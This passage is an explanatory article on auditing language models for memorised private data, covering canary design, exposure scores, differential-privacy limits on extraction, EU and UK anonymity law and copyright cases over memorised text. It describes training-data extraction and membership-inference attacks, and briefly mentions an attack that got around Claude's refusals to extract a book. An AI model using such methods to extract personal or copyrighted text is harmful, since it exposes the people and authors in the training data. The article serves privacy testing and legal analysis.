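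Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) introduced the method in *The Secret Sharer*. They added one sentence, "My social security number is 078-05-1120", to five megabytes of financial news and trained a small model on the result. When they gave the model the start of the sentence and the first two to four digits, it completed the number. The model was too small to store the whole training text, and they had stopped training before it began to overfit.

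### The exposure score

A model can partly memorise a secret without producing it when prompted. To detect this, Carlini and colleagues calculate the probability that the model gives to every possible secret in the same sentence, then sort the secrets from most to least probable. The true secret's position in this list is its rank, and its exposure is

exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank)

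A four-digit code has 10,000 possible values, so its exposure can range from 0 to 13.29:

| Rank of the true code | Exposure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 13.29 |
| 10 | 9.97 |
| 100 | 6.64 |
| 5,000 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 0 |

An attacker could draw up the same list and try the codes in order, so the rank is the number of guesses they would need. Each additional point of exposure halves that number. But few outsiders could do this, because it requires knowing the exact wording around the secret, knowing the secret's format, and being able to read the model's probabilities.

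High exposure doesn't mean an ordinary user will see the secret. In one test, the researchers planted "The random number is 281265017". The model ranked this number first out of a billion, which gives the maximum exposure of about 30, and it was about 15 times as probable as the second-ranked number. But the most likely digit after "The random number is" was 0, so greedy decoding would have produced the wrong first digit.

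Scoring a billion numbers takes a lot of computation, so testers often estimate exposure from a sample. *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* (2026), for example, compares each canary with 256 others of the same type that the model was never trained on. Simple counting can't show an exposure much above 8 with so few alternatives, but testers can fit a curve to the probabilities and extrapolate.

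Carlini and colleagues also used exposure to test Smart Compose, a Google feature that suggests ways to finish sentences in emails. Google trained it on the emails of millions of users. The canaries were short phrases with one or three secret words in the middle. Even a canary planted 10,000 times among about a billion word sequences reached an exposure of only 10, which put it in the most probable thousandth of possible phrases. If the secret was three words from a vocabulary of 20,000, an attacker would still have had nearly eight billion phrases to try.

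### How the choice of canary changes the result

Carlini and colleagues found that a canary's exact format made little difference, but more recent experiments at OpenAI found that other choices matter a great deal. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the open model GPT-OSS-20B to classify questions from bank customers. They planted 64 canaries, each with an invented customer name and a random four-digit code.

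Each training example paired a request with a reply that contained the code, and the model learned to predict only the reply. The request also contained the code in one version of the experiment and had "[redacted]" in its place in the other.

When the request contained the code, the median exposure stayed below 1.2 even after each canary had appeared 64 times in training. When the code was redacted from the request, the median reached the maximum of 13.29 by 16 appearances. In both cases, the researchers hid the code when they measured exposure. If the code is in the request, the model can produce the right reply by copying it, so training does little to make the model memorise it. When the researchers put a different code in the request, the model trained on visible codes copied the new one every time.

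A tester at a clinic could therefore get opposite results from the same secret. If patients type their email addresses and the assistant repeats them, a canary whose address appears only in the reply would exaggerate the risk. If the assistant instead takes addresses from a database that the model can't see, a canary with the address in the request would hide the risk. The tester has to look at how the real records are laid out to choose the right canary. Using that knowledge gives the simulated attacker no clue to the planted secret.

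The timing of a canary also matters, but its effect depends on the learning rate, which controls how much each batch of examples changes the model's weights. These are the median exposures for redacted canaries that appeared eight times:

| Part of training in which the canaries appeared | Constant learning rate | Falling learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| First fifth | 3.68 | 8.76 |
| Middle fifth | 8.74 | 8.16 |
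| Last fifth | 13.29 | 1.32 |

Other canaries in the same training run can change the result too. The median exposure of canaries that appeared four times was 3.36 when every canary appeared four times, but 13.29 when the run also included canaries that appeared more often. Conversely, *Detectability without Interference* (2026) reports that many canaries planted in one run can interfere with one another and become harder to detect. It proposes designing them to interfere as little as possible.

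Schwarzschild and colleagues make no claim about how often a model would leak real private records. They advise auditors to test with the secret visible, hidden and replaced, and to report exposure separately from exact recovery.

### Canaries that a language model writes

Researchers at Google looked for canaries that reveal leakage as clearly as possible. A good canary, they argue, should be unusual enough to leave a distinct trace but close enough to ordinary text for the model to learn it. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on about 466,000 Enron emails. They used LoRA, a cheap method that trains only a small set of added weights. They compared six kinds of canary, which require different amounts of knowledge about the emails:

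| Kind of canary | Contents | What its maker needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Model-written | An invented company email written by Gemma | The general subject and format |
| Random | 60 random tokens | Nothing |
| Template | A sentence with an invented name, age, address, job and phone number | Nothing |
| Real email | An Enron email from outside the ordinary training set | The email itself |
| Real opening | 30 tokens from a real email, then 30 written by Gemma | The openings of real emails |
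| Token pair | Two tokens that each occur once in the training data but never side by side, repeated 30 times | How often each token and pair occurs |

The researchers generated the model-written canaries at different temperatures. A higher temperature makes the model more likely to pick improbable tokens. At a temperature of 1, the emails read normally and discuss topics such as power prices. At 2, they start normally but soon turn into gibberish in several languages.

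The researchers made 6,000 canaries of each kind, planted a random 3,000 and kept the other 3,000 as controls. In the main experiments, each planted canary appeared ten times, so canaries replaced 6.4 per cent of the training emails. The attack gave the model the first 50 tokens of a canary and used greedy decoding to produce the next 10. The researchers counted exact completions and also those within one to five edits of the true text. They report the difference between the two groups, which they call lift:

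lift = planted canaries completed − control canaries completed

If the model completed 700 planted canaries and 100 held-out controls, the lift would be 600. Subtracting the control completions removes lucky guesses from the count.

Model-written canaries sampled at temperatures between 0.8 and 1.5 had the highest lift. The researchers left token pairs out of this test because a model can easily continue the pattern after 25 repetitions of the same pair.

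A second attack tested membership inference. The attacker had the first 60 tokens of a canary and compared their probability under the model before and after fine-tuning. Higher temperatures worked better for this attack. Random tokens gave weak results unless each canary appeared 30 times, so a tester who planted only a few copies might have wrongly concluded that the model was safe. In a smaller version of Gemma, the best temperature rose with the number of weights the researchers trained. When they trained all the weights, ten copies were enough for the model to memorise random tokens as well.

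Mitchell and colleagues also tested a less powerful attacker, who sees only text that the fine-tuned model has generated. An organisation might release such text because it considers this safer than releasing the model. The researchers generated 100,000 emails, trained a second model on them, and checked whether that model found the planted canaries more probable than the controls. This is the share of planted canaries that the test detected when it wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the controls:

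| Kind of canary, ten copies each | Detected |
|---|---|
| Random tokens | 2.4% |
| Real email | 12.3% |
| Real opening | 17.2% |
| Model-written, temperature 1 | 18.0% |
| Model-written, temperature 2 | 32.7% |

With three copies of each canary, the highest rate for any kind tested was 2.8 per cent, not far above the 1 per cent expected by chance.

### Why auditors assume a well-informed attacker

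Mitchell and colleagues give their simulated attacker "at least as much power and information as a realistic adversary" would have. If an attack fails with these advantages, it should also fail for someone who knows less. But if a poorly informed attacker fails, the tester can't tell whether a better-informed one would succeed.

This assumption tends to overstate what an outsider can do. In the completion test, the attacker already has 50 exact tokens of someone's email. In the membership test, they have the whole text and learn only whether the developer used it for training. They also have access to the model's probabilities before and after fine-tuning.

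Canaries can also make leakage look worse than it is for ordinary records. In the test on generated emails, the best canaries were almost three times as easy to detect as real emails. Even the real emails appeared ten times each, whereas a patient's message may appear only once.

Token pairs go furthest in this direction. Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models*, developed more detectable canaries because they considered earlier ones too weak for a reliable audit. An outsider could not construct such a pair, because that requires counting every token in the private data. The counts don't help anyone guess a secret, but they let the tester choose a target that stands out as much as possible. Mitchell and colleagues object that such text could not occur in a real user's data. Their own canaries don't require access to the private emails, which also avoids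 the question of whether a tester may lawfully read private data for this purpose.

Like other tests that allow one greedy answer to one prompt, the completion test does not set an upper limit on what can be extracted. Mitchell and colleagues themselves warn that a good audit result is often not enough to consider a model private.

The tester's knowledge can also affect which result they report. In one comparison with an older attack on generated text, the researchers took the highest score their second model reached at any point in training. An attacker without the answers wouldn't know when to stop training.

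All these audits require the tester to plant canaries before or during training. To test a finished model, the tester can instead use random strings already in its training data, such as cryptographic keys and shortened web links. Rossi et al. (2025), in *Privacy Auditing for Large Language Models with Natural Identifiers*, point out that anyone can generate more strings in the same format to serve as controls. The tester still needs to know which strings were in the training data.

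### The extraction game

Canary tests measure what particular attacks achieve. To calculate a limit that covers every attack, a researcher must first define what an attacker may know and do. Che and colleagues define this as a game, which works as follows for a clinic that gives each patient a random seven-digit number:

1. The record has a public part, such as "Name: Doreen Pask. Patient number:", and a secret part, her number.
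2. The developer trains a model on this record and all the others.
3. The attacker queries the model as often as they like, reads its token probabilities and uses any decoding rule.
4. The attacker submits a list of at most *m* guesses and wins if the true number is on it.

An auditor who planted the secret may use it only for scoring, so the queries and the list of guesses must not depend on it. The game limits the number of guesses but not the number of queries, as in the Recall@50 tests by Furukawa and Oprea.

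The guess baseline, *k*, is the highest chance that any list of *m* guesses could have without the model, given everything the attacker already knows. If all the possible numbers are equally likely, *k* is simply *m* divided by how many there are. With 50 guesses and ten million possible patient numbers,

k = 50 / 10,000,000 = 0.000005

or 0.0005 per cent.

Che and colleagues even assume that the attacker knows the rest of the training data. If another record quotes Pask's number, they count the attacker's chance of learning it there as prior knowledge, not as a leak from her own record. A limit that holds for this attacker also holds for an outsider, who would almost never have read the clinic's other records.

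The baseline *k* is the success rate of the best possible guesses, which makes it stricter than the controls in the study by Mitchell and colleagues. Those controls measure how often one attack succeeds on canaries the model has not seen, so a poor attack could complete none of them even though someone with the same information could guess many.

### The limit that differential privacy sets

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee about how much any one record can influence the outcome of a calculation, in this case a trained model. The parameter ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the guarantee. For any possible outcome,

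P(outcome with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(outcome without the record)

and the same must hold with the two sides swapped. The number e is about 2.718. If ε is 0, the record has no influence at all. If ε is 1, it can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of at most 2.7, and if ε is 8, by a factor of about 2,981. Developers usually obtain the guarantee by limiting how far each example can change the weights during training and adding random noise.

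The limit on extraction follows in two steps. Without Pask's record, the attacker wins with a probability of at most *k*. Adding the record can multiply this by at most e^ε, so the attacker's chance of winning is at most e^ε × k. The same reasoning applies to losing. Without the record, the attacker loses with a probability of at least 1 − k, and adding it can divide this by at most e^ε. The chance of winning is therefore also at most 1 − e^(−ε) × (1 − k). Che and colleagues combine the two limits:

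chance of extraction ≤ min(e^ε × k, 1 − e^(−ε) × (1 − k))

For Pask's seven-digit number, 50 guesses and ε = 8, the first limit is

2,981 × 0.000005 ≈ 0.015

so no attack can succeed more than about 1.5 per cent of the time. That is almost 3,000 times the guess baseline, but still low.

Now suppose that the attacker has found an old appointment sheet listing 200 patient numbers without names, and knows that Pask's is one of them. With 50 guesses, *k* is 50/200, or 25 per cent. The first limit is now far above 1 and therefore useless. The second is

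1 − 0.000335 × 0.75 ≈ 0.9997

The attacker's chance may therefore be as high as 99.97 per cent. The model and ε are unchanged, but the guarantee no longer gives this attacker's target any practical protection.

The next table adds a date of birth, assuming that all dates over 70 years are equally likely. The attacker has 50 guesses in every case:

| ε | Random seven-digit number | Date of birth | Number narrowed to 200 candidates |
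|---|---|---|---|
| No model (guess baseline) | 0.0005% | 0.2% | 25% |
| 1 | 0.0014% | 0.5% | 68% |
| 4 | 0.03% | 10.7% | 98.6% |
| 8 | 1.5% | 99.97% | 99.97% |

With ε = 8, the guarantee does not usefully protect a date of birth, even if the attacker knows nothing about the person's age. The same ε can therefore be adequate for one detail in a record and inadequate for another.

Repeating a secret weakens the limit further. If the number appears in two of Pask's messages and the guarantee covers one message at a time, ε doubles to 16 and the limit for the seven-digit number rises from 1.5 per cent to almost 100 per cent. Testers can study this by planting several copies of a canary.

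The limit is an upper bound, and the actual extraction rate can be lower. Che and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia 410M with differential privacy, using values of ε up to 16 and up to eight copies of each canary, and extracted no canaries. They also prove that no lower limit holds for every method that meets the guarantee, by constructing one that reaches the limit for baselines of the form m/N, where N is the number of equally likely secrets. Developers usually accept a slightly weaker guarantee with a second parameter, δ (delta), a small probability that adds to the limit.

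*Beyond Indistinguishability* (Liu, Evans and Xiong, 2026) quotes an earlier limit, e^ε / (e^ε − 1 + 1/k), to which δ is also added where it applies. For the two attackers in the example, this limit gives 1.5 and 99.9 per cent, similar to the results already given.

### When a recovered canary proves little

A successful audit shows that a model leaks at least as much as the attack recovered. If that is more than the claimed ε allows, the claim is false. But a tester can refute a claim this way only if the canary is hard enough to guess.

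Suppose a developer claims that ε is 8, and a tester plants four-digit codes and allows one guess for each. The guess baseline is 0.01 per cent, but the limit is almost 30 per cent. Recovering a quarter of the codes would be strong evidence of memorisation but would still be consistent with the developer's claim. With random nine-digit numbers, the limit would be about 0.0003 per cent. If the claim were true, a tester who planted 3,000 of these numbers would have less than a 1 per cent chance of recovering even one.

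Che and colleagues demonstrate the problem with two canaries in a simple simulated system with ε = 1, where the attacker could make four guesses. One canary came from a set of unequally likely values. The attacker could guess it 35.5 per cent of the time without the system and 41 per cent of the time with the system, well below the limit of 76 per cent. The other canary was one of 1,024 equally likely values, and the attack recovered it only about 1 per cent of the time.

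The researchers also planted canaries sampled from a language model. Some were so easy to guess that differential privacy with ε = 4 could not guarantee that extraction would stay below 10 per cent. Guesses made without the trained model were right 32.1 per cent of the time for these canaries and never right in 39 attempts for the harder ones. The model trained with differential privacy revealed neither kind.

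Long random secrets give the strongest proof of memorisation when they leak, but Mitchell and colleagues found that random tokens are harder for a model to memorise under LoRA. More natural text can make memorisation easier to detect, but a correct completion is then more likely to be a guess. One compromise is to put a random number in an ordinary sentence, as in *The Secret Sharer*, because the tester can calculate the exact chance of guessing the number.

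Membership inference can still detect a canary that is easy to guess, because it compares planted canaries with similar ones that the model hasn't seen. Mitchell and colleagues tried this on a smaller Gemma, which they had trained with too little noise for the formal guarantee to have any practical worth. Each canary appeared once. Only model-written canaries passed the researchers' threshold for concern, so a tester who used any other kind would have found no cause for concern. The threshold was equivalent to detecting 75 per cent of the planted canaries while wrongly flagging 25 per cent of the controls.

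Che and colleagues also show that loss-based audits, which use only the probabilities a model assigns to a record's own text, can miss content that another prompt would extract.

Differential privacy limits how much a record adds to an attacker's chance of success, not how high that chance is overall. Liu and colleagues give the example of a famous copyrighted book, whose text is so predictable that a model may be likely to reproduce a passage even without a particular copy in its training data. The guarantee can then hold even though the model readily outputs the passage. In other cases, a record can greatly increase the probability of a private detail that is still very unlikely to appear. Che and colleagues' formula is consistent with both cases, since any attack that often succeeds despite a strong guarantee must start from a high guess baseline.

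## What the law assumes an attacker can do

Regulators and courts have to decide what an attacker knows, as does anyone who uses Che and colleagues' formula to calculate a limit on extraction. The answer can determine whether EU data protection law applies to a trained model. In copyright cases, it affects whether a copy obtained with an elaborate prompt counts against the developer.

### When is a model anonymous?

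The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, but not anonymous information. If a clinic's model is anonymous, the GDPR does not restrict its publication. Otherwise, the clinic needs a legal basis for using the model, and patients keep their rights over any of their data that it contains.

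Under Recital 26, an explanatory passage in the GDPR, regulators decide whether a person is identifiable by considering "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the controller or another person. The controller is the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, here the clinic. Regulators exclude attacks that are possible only in theory, but they can count a method that nobody has tried yet.

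The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, applied this test to AI in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The Irish regulator had asked whether a model trained on personal data always falls outside the definition of personal data. The board said no, because information about people can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, so regulators have to assess each model separately. A model built to reproduce a person's data, such as one that imitates somebody's voice, can't be anonymous.

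For any other model, the developer has to show that two things are very unlikely: that somebody could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, and that somebody could obtain such data, intentionally or not, by querying it. The second can happen without an attacker, since a patient who asks a clinic's chatbot an ordinary question might receive another patient's phone number.

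The EDPB requires both likelihoods to be "insignificant" but sets no threshold and doesn't say how many queries or guesses to allow. They must be insignificant for any data subject, meaning every individual in the training data. An average leak rate can't establish this, because details repeated often in the training data leak far more than the average.

### Which attacks the developer should test

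The EDPB tells regulators to consider the training data, the model, who has access to it, and the available technology. It also tells them to consider what additional information a particular person might have, and how much time and money that person would need to obtain it. These last two points allow for attackers with different knowledge, since an acquaintance already knows Doreen Pask's name and a stranger would have to find it.

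The level of testing can also depend on who can use the model. Anyone might attack a public model, possibly with methods the developer has not thought of. Normally only employees can use an internal model, but the board also wants developers to consider unintended third parties and accidental disclosure of the model.

A filter that removes email addresses from a chatbot's replies may protect against someone who types questions, but it does nothing against someone who has the model's weights. The board says that an assessment of anonymity should also consider direct access to the model, so a developer who tests only through the chat window has not assessed all of the risk.

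The board lists several attacks that a developer might test. Besides membership inference, they include:

- **Attribute inference:** working out an undisclosed detail about a person.
- **Regurgitation:** getting the model to output training data.
- **Model inversion and reconstruction:** working backwards from the model or its outputs to the data.
- **Exfiltration:** getting data out of the model or the system around it.

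Membership inference can matter even when the attacker already has the text. If an employer has a copy of Pask's message and learns that the clinic trained its model on the message, the employer also learns that she contacted the clinic.

The board acknowledges that a model's resistance to well-known attacks is evidence only about those attacks. ChatGPT, for example, appeared safe until Nasr and colleagues found their unusual prompt. The board also expects developers to document which attackers they had in mind, who ran the tests, how and when the tests were run, and the results. If a regulator can't confirm from these records that the developer's measures were effective, it may conclude that the developer has not met its duty of accountability.

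### Does the developer's own knowledge count?

The words "controller or another person" appear to include the developer. The clinic has every message it used for training, so it could write a true prefix for every patient. If regulators treated this as a means reasonably likely to be used, discoverable extraction would be a suitable legal test, and many fine-tuned models would fail it.

The EDPB gives this reading some support. It expects developers to assess the risk of identification by the controller as well as by others. It also refers regulators to a 2014 opinion on anonymisation by its predecessor, the Article 29 Working Party. The Working Party said that a dataset stripped of names can still be personal data while the controller keeps the original records.

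But the board's two conditions concern personal data that somebody could obtain from the model. If the clinic types in Pask's whole message up to "Email:", it learns only what it could already read in its own file. Nobody seems reasonably likely to do this except to test the model. The board doesn't discuss true prefixes or say whether a tester should use them.

The developer's knowledge is more clearly relevant after the model has answered. Suppose the model outputs "numbness in the left hand since March, worse at night" without a name. A stranger probably couldn't tell who this describes, but the clinic could search its files and find Pask. Those files are additional information that makes her identifiable. On this reading, the clinic's records count in deciding whether an output identifies someone, even if they are an unrealistic source of prompts.

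An employee may know less than the clinic but more than a stranger. A receptionist who can use the model but can't open medical files may know patients' names and what their records look like. That knowledge makes the dataset-format prompt that Furukawa and Oprea tested a realistic attack on an internal model.

### Whose means matter

In September 2025, the EU's highest court ruled on a similar question about data that one organisation had passed to another. The case followed the 2017 collapse of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. The court's press release, *Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal data* (2025), explains that the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency for failing banks, had to decide whether to compensate the bank's former shareholders and creditors. They sent comments to the SRB, which passed some of them to the accountancy firm Deloitte with codes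 in place of names. Only the SRB could match the codes to people.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, objected that the SRB had not told the people concerned that Deloitte might receive their data. In *EDPS v SRB*, the court held that the comments related to the people who wrote them because they expressed personal opinions. It also held that coded data is not necessarily personal data for a recipient who cannot realistically identify anyone. The same dataset can therefore be personal for one party and not for another, as datenschutz notizen explains in *Pseudonymised data not always personal according to the latest CJEU judgement*.

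This did not excuse the SRB. According to Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025), the court assessed the duty to inform people from the controller's viewpoint at the time of collection. The SRB knew then who had written each comment, whether or not Deloitte could later identify the writers.

The case was not about AI models, and the EDPB had published its opinion nine months earlier. If the same reasoning applies to models, a clinic's model might contain personal data for the clinic but not for a company that licenses it and can't extract anything about the patients. The comparison is imperfect because Deloitte needed a separate key to find the names, whereas a company with the model's weights might recover names from the model itself. A test for that company should therefore use knowledge the company could have, such as a patient's name or a redacted record. A test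 with true prefixes would reveal little about what the company could extract.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed adding a version of this approach to the GDPR in its Digital Omnibus package. Under the proposal, information would not be personal data for one organisation merely because another organisation could identify the person. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) calls this an "entity-relative" test and reports that a compromise text of 21 May 2026 removed it.

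White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the Council, which represents the member states, confirmed its position in October 2026. It wants to keep the existing definition and add standards for pseudonymisation, the replacement of names with codes. The EDPB and the EDPS had also opposed the Commission's change. As of 22 October, the European Parliament had not yet agreed its own position, so negotiations between the institutions could not begin. The existing definition, as the court interprets it, therefore still applies.

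### The French and British approaches

France's data protection regulator, the CNIL, published guidance in July 2025 on deciding whether the GDPR applies to a model. The CNIL expects developers who train on personal data to analyse and document the risk of extraction, which may require them to attack their own model. It gives more weight to safeguards around a model than the EDPB's remarks on filters might suggest. Even if a model is not anonymous, a developer may be able to build it into a system from which users are very unlikely to obtain personal data.

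Such attacks are difficult for a company to run without specialists, because most of the methods come from academic papers. In June 2025, the CNIL announced PANAME (Privacy Auditing of AI Models), a project with the French cybersecurity agency, the government's digital experts and researchers led by Inria. They planned a software library, at least partly open source, to standardise how organisations test models for leaks. Shared software would make results easier to compare, but each tester would still have to choose what the simulated attacker knows.

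The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) describes its attacker in more detail. In its anonymisation guidance, first published in 2012 and replaced in 2025, it tells organisations to imagine a "motivated intruder" who wants to identify somebody in the data. The intruder starts without prior knowledge but is reasonably competent. They can use the internet, libraries and public documents, question people who may know more, or advertise for information. The ICO doesn't assume that they have special equipment or specialist skills such as hacking, or that they would commit a crime such as burglary.

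The intruder starts with no prior knowledge but can gather some. They could ask Pask's neighbour about her age and family, or a colleague about her illness, and put the answers in a prompt. They could not use the clinic's records, because stealing those would be a crime. They therefore could not prompt with a true prefix from a private message unless somebody had already leaked it.

The limit on skills is harder to apply to language models. Anyone can type a question into a chatbot, but few people could run the search that Furukawa and Oprea designed. Given only patients' names, that search found about four times as many email addresses as ordinary sampling. Ordinary sampling is closer to what the basic motivated intruder could do. Once somebody publishes a tool that automates the search, though, an intruder can run it without specialist skills.

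The ICO's 2012 code also distinguished identification from an educated guess, because a guess could be wrong. An attacker with 50 possible addresses for Pask and no way to tell which is correct has mostly guesses. The EDPB seems less willing to disregard such results. It says that people may extract inaccurate as well as accurate personal data from a model, because some of the data is statistically inferred.

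### The *Times*'s prompts

In copyright disputes, the tester is often the owner of the work. The *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 and gave examples of GPT-4 continuing the newspaper's articles almost word for word. According to Cooper and Grimmelmann, the prompts ranged from one sentence to several paragraphs of the original article.

OpenAI replied publicly in January 2024 that the *Times* seemed to have manipulated its prompts, often by including long excerpts, and might have picked its examples from many attempts. It called this misuse "not typical or allowed user activity". In a court filing the next month, it claimed that the newspaper had needed tens of thousands of attempts. The *Times*'s lawyers replied that the newspaper had simply used OpenAI's product to look for evidence of copying.

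The newspaper's complaint also included an example closer to ordinary use. A user told ChatGPT that a paywall kept them from reading the article "Snow Fall" and asked for its first paragraph. ChatGPT supplied it, then supplied the next paragraph when asked. The user gave the article's title but none of its text.

Even a prompt that contains part of an article can be realistic. Newspapers often show the opening of an article to people who haven't paid, and a reader could paste that into a chatbot to get the rest. The better objection to the *Times*'s longest prompts is that someone who already has several paragraphs may have little reason to extract more.

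Anthropic made a similar argument when music publishers sued it over song lyrics. It said typical users don't ask its chatbot Claude for existing lyrics, because they can find them more easily on free websites. Cooper and Grimmelmann respond that it is an empirical question how people use these systems, and that only the companies had the data to answer it.

OpenAI has since offered some of that evidence. According to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026), the company told the court on 23 October 2026 that its expert had found 24 verbatim outputs in 20 million chats. At that rate, about one in 830,000, a billion chats would produce about 1,200 such outputs. The count depends on how long a match has to be and which works the expert looked for.

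This figure is better evidence about ordinary use than the *Times*'s selected examples, but it doesn't measure how much the model has memorised, because most people in the sample were presumably not trying to obtain articles.

The news publishers dispute OpenAI's wider defence that training on their articles was fair use, an exception in US copyright law. Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments* reports that the publishers accused OpenAI and Microsoft of wanting to be able to copy entire articles freely. The court had not ruled by 2 November 2026, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

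### Simple prompts in Munich

A German court reached the question of memorisation first. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. GEMA's tests used simple prompts that asked for a song's lyrics by title. ChatGPT returned some lyrics in full and others with small changes.

On 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court rejected OpenAI's arguments that its models don't store particular songs and that users are responsible for what they prompt the system to produce. It held that the lyrics were memorised in the model, which made the model a reproduction, and that the outputs also infringed copyright. It held OpenAI rather than the users responsible for the outputs because the prompts were simple. The judges therefore did not have to decide whether an elaborate prompt containing half the song would have led to the same result.

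The same chamber ruled against the music generator Suno in July 2026. The case concerned six well-known songs, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young", which the court found recognisable in the music Suno generated during GEMA's tests. The Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *KI und Urheberrechte* reports that the presiding judge, Elke Schwager, could not accept that copyright would disappear between training on a song and reproducing it. Schwager also held Suno responsible for its outputs because it controlled all the earlier steps. Suno replied that the court had misunderstood how its technology works and how people use it.

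Neither judgment is final. *KI-Urteil* (2026), published on 31 July, reports that an appeal in the OpenAI case was pending and that Suno was considering one.

In November 2025, the High Court in London had reached the opposite conclusion about an image generator, Stable Diffusion, in Getty Images' lawsuit against Stability AI. The judge found that the model had learned from Getty's photographs without storing them and was therefore not an infringing copy.

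### Is the copy in the model?

Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that memorisation happens during training, so a user who writes an "adversarial" prompt does not create the copy, and the user's intentions do not affect what is in the weights.

They argue that a model can contain a work even if it reproduces the text in only some of its answers, just as a faulty jukebox that plays the selected record half the time still contains the record. US law helps their argument because it defines a copy as an object from which a work "can be" perceived or reproduced.

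Cooper and Grimmelmann require a probability high enough to rule out coincidence, because even a program that types random letters has a nonzero chance of producing *A Tale of Two Cities* without containing the novel. They also describe the probability as "realistic" and "meaningful", which suggests a higher threshold, but they leave the courts to decide how high.

They accept that ordinary use can matter in other parts of a case. How often common prompts produce memorised text probably affects whether a use is fair, how much a company should pay, and whether a judge should order it to stop. They point out that companies expect attacks and build defences against them. They note that a payment company can't escape responsibility for a data breach by saying the hacker's behaviour was unusual, but leave open whether AI companies should have similar duties.

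Lemley and Cooper expect judges to decide that a model contains a copy of a work only if it is "straightforward" to extract that work in outputs. They call this result unsatisfying as policy but the most likely one under current law. No US court had yet decided whether a model is itself a copy of the works it has memorised. Lemley has represented several AI companies in copyright cases, as the paper discloses, but was not working for any clients as of July 2026.

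Cooper is an author of both papers, whose conclusions are compatible. The first explains where the memorised text is, and the second predicts when a judge will treat it as a copy. A model could therefore have memorised a book in the technical sense without being a copy of it under the law. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) also argues for treating memorisation and copyright as separate questions.

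Whether a model contains a copy of a book affects what a court can order. Lemley told The Atlantic in January 2026 (*AI's Memorization Crisis*) that a model might contain a copy or only instructions for making one on request. If judges decide that it contains a copy, copyright owners could ask them to have the model destroyed.

### How these attackers compare with the tests

Each legal standard corresponds to a different kind of experiment, although none fits exactly:

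| Standard | What the attacker may have | Closest experiments |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, public model | The weights, current methods, and whatever a particular person could know or find out | Prompts with a name, a redacted record or no private data |
| GDPR, internal model | An employee's access and knowledge | Prompts that copy the format of the records |
| UK motivated intruder | Public sources and answers from people who know the target, but no specialist skills | Name-only prompts with ordinary sampling |
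| OpenAI's "typical" user | An ordinary request | Counting copied text in real chats |
| Munich ruling against OpenAI | The title of a song | Simple requests for a named work |
| Straightforward extraction, as Lemley and Cooper predict | Not yet defined | Attacks that start from a work's opening words |

The table leaves out true prefixes from private records because it isn't clear that any of these attackers would have them. A developer might still test with them to be cautious, but would then have to check whether someone with less knowledge could obtain the same details. Otherwise, a model could seem to fail the GDPR's test because of an attack that nobody is reasonably likely to make.

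For books, the word "straightforward" is hard to apply. Extracting *Harry Potter* from Llama 3.1 70B required only a few words of the book, but it also required the model's weights and a special search method. The attack on Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to get around the model's refusals instead. A judge might consider either method straightforward for a researcher but impractical for a reader. Under Lemley and Cooper's standard, the same model could also be a copy of *Harry Potter* but not of *Sandman Slim*, which a similar attempt failed to extract.

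The two areas of law also give testers opposite incentives. A developer that wants to call its model anonymous benefits from simulating a weak attacker, while a publisher looking for evidence of copying benefits from simulating a strong one. The publisher needs only one prompt that works, even if thousands of others failed. The developer has to show that extraction is unlikely for everyone in the training data, including people whose details no tester has tried to extract.

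## Whether testers may use training data to write their prompts

A developer who must show that a model is unlikely to reveal personal details already holds the training records that would make the strongest prompts. But copying these records into a test can harm the people they describe, and both data protection law and dataset licences restrict it. How serious these problems are depends on what the tester takes from the data.

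### Four kinds of material

Suppose that a clinic has fine-tuned a model on its patients' messages and asks a tester to check it for leaks. The tester could write prompts from any of these:

| Material | What the tester sees | What the test itself could leak | Could an attacker have it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim records | Names, contact details and illnesses | Whole messages, through prompt files, logs or a published example | Rarely, unless somebody has stolen or leaked them |
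| Redacted records | The illness and its circumstances | The identity of a patient with a recognisable story | Sometimes, for example a research partner |
| Statistics, such as token counts or rare codes | Numbers, and the words or codes they belong to | The fact that somebody in the data has a rare condition | Hardly ever, if the counts are exact and the data is private |
| Synthetic records | Invented people in a realistic format | Almost nothing, if their author did not work from real records | Yes, anyone who knows the general format could write them |

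Using verbatim training records in a test is risky both because the tester reads them and because the test copies them. The test stores its prompts in a file and the model's answers in a log, and if the model runs on another company's servers, that company may keep a log too. The LM-Extraction benchmark consists of public text, but a clinic that released a similar set of prefixes and suffixes from its patients' messages would be publishing those messages.

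Redacting a name can leave other details that identify the person. A message about a work injury from a town's only female bus driver still identifies her after her name is removed. Stibbe and colleagues make the same point about coded hospital records, in which a combination of ordinary events can be distinctive.

Synthetic records are safe only if nobody derived them from real ones. If the tester asks a language model to rewrite patients' messages with new names, the rewritten messages may keep the real patients' symptoms and addresses.

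### When a count points to one person

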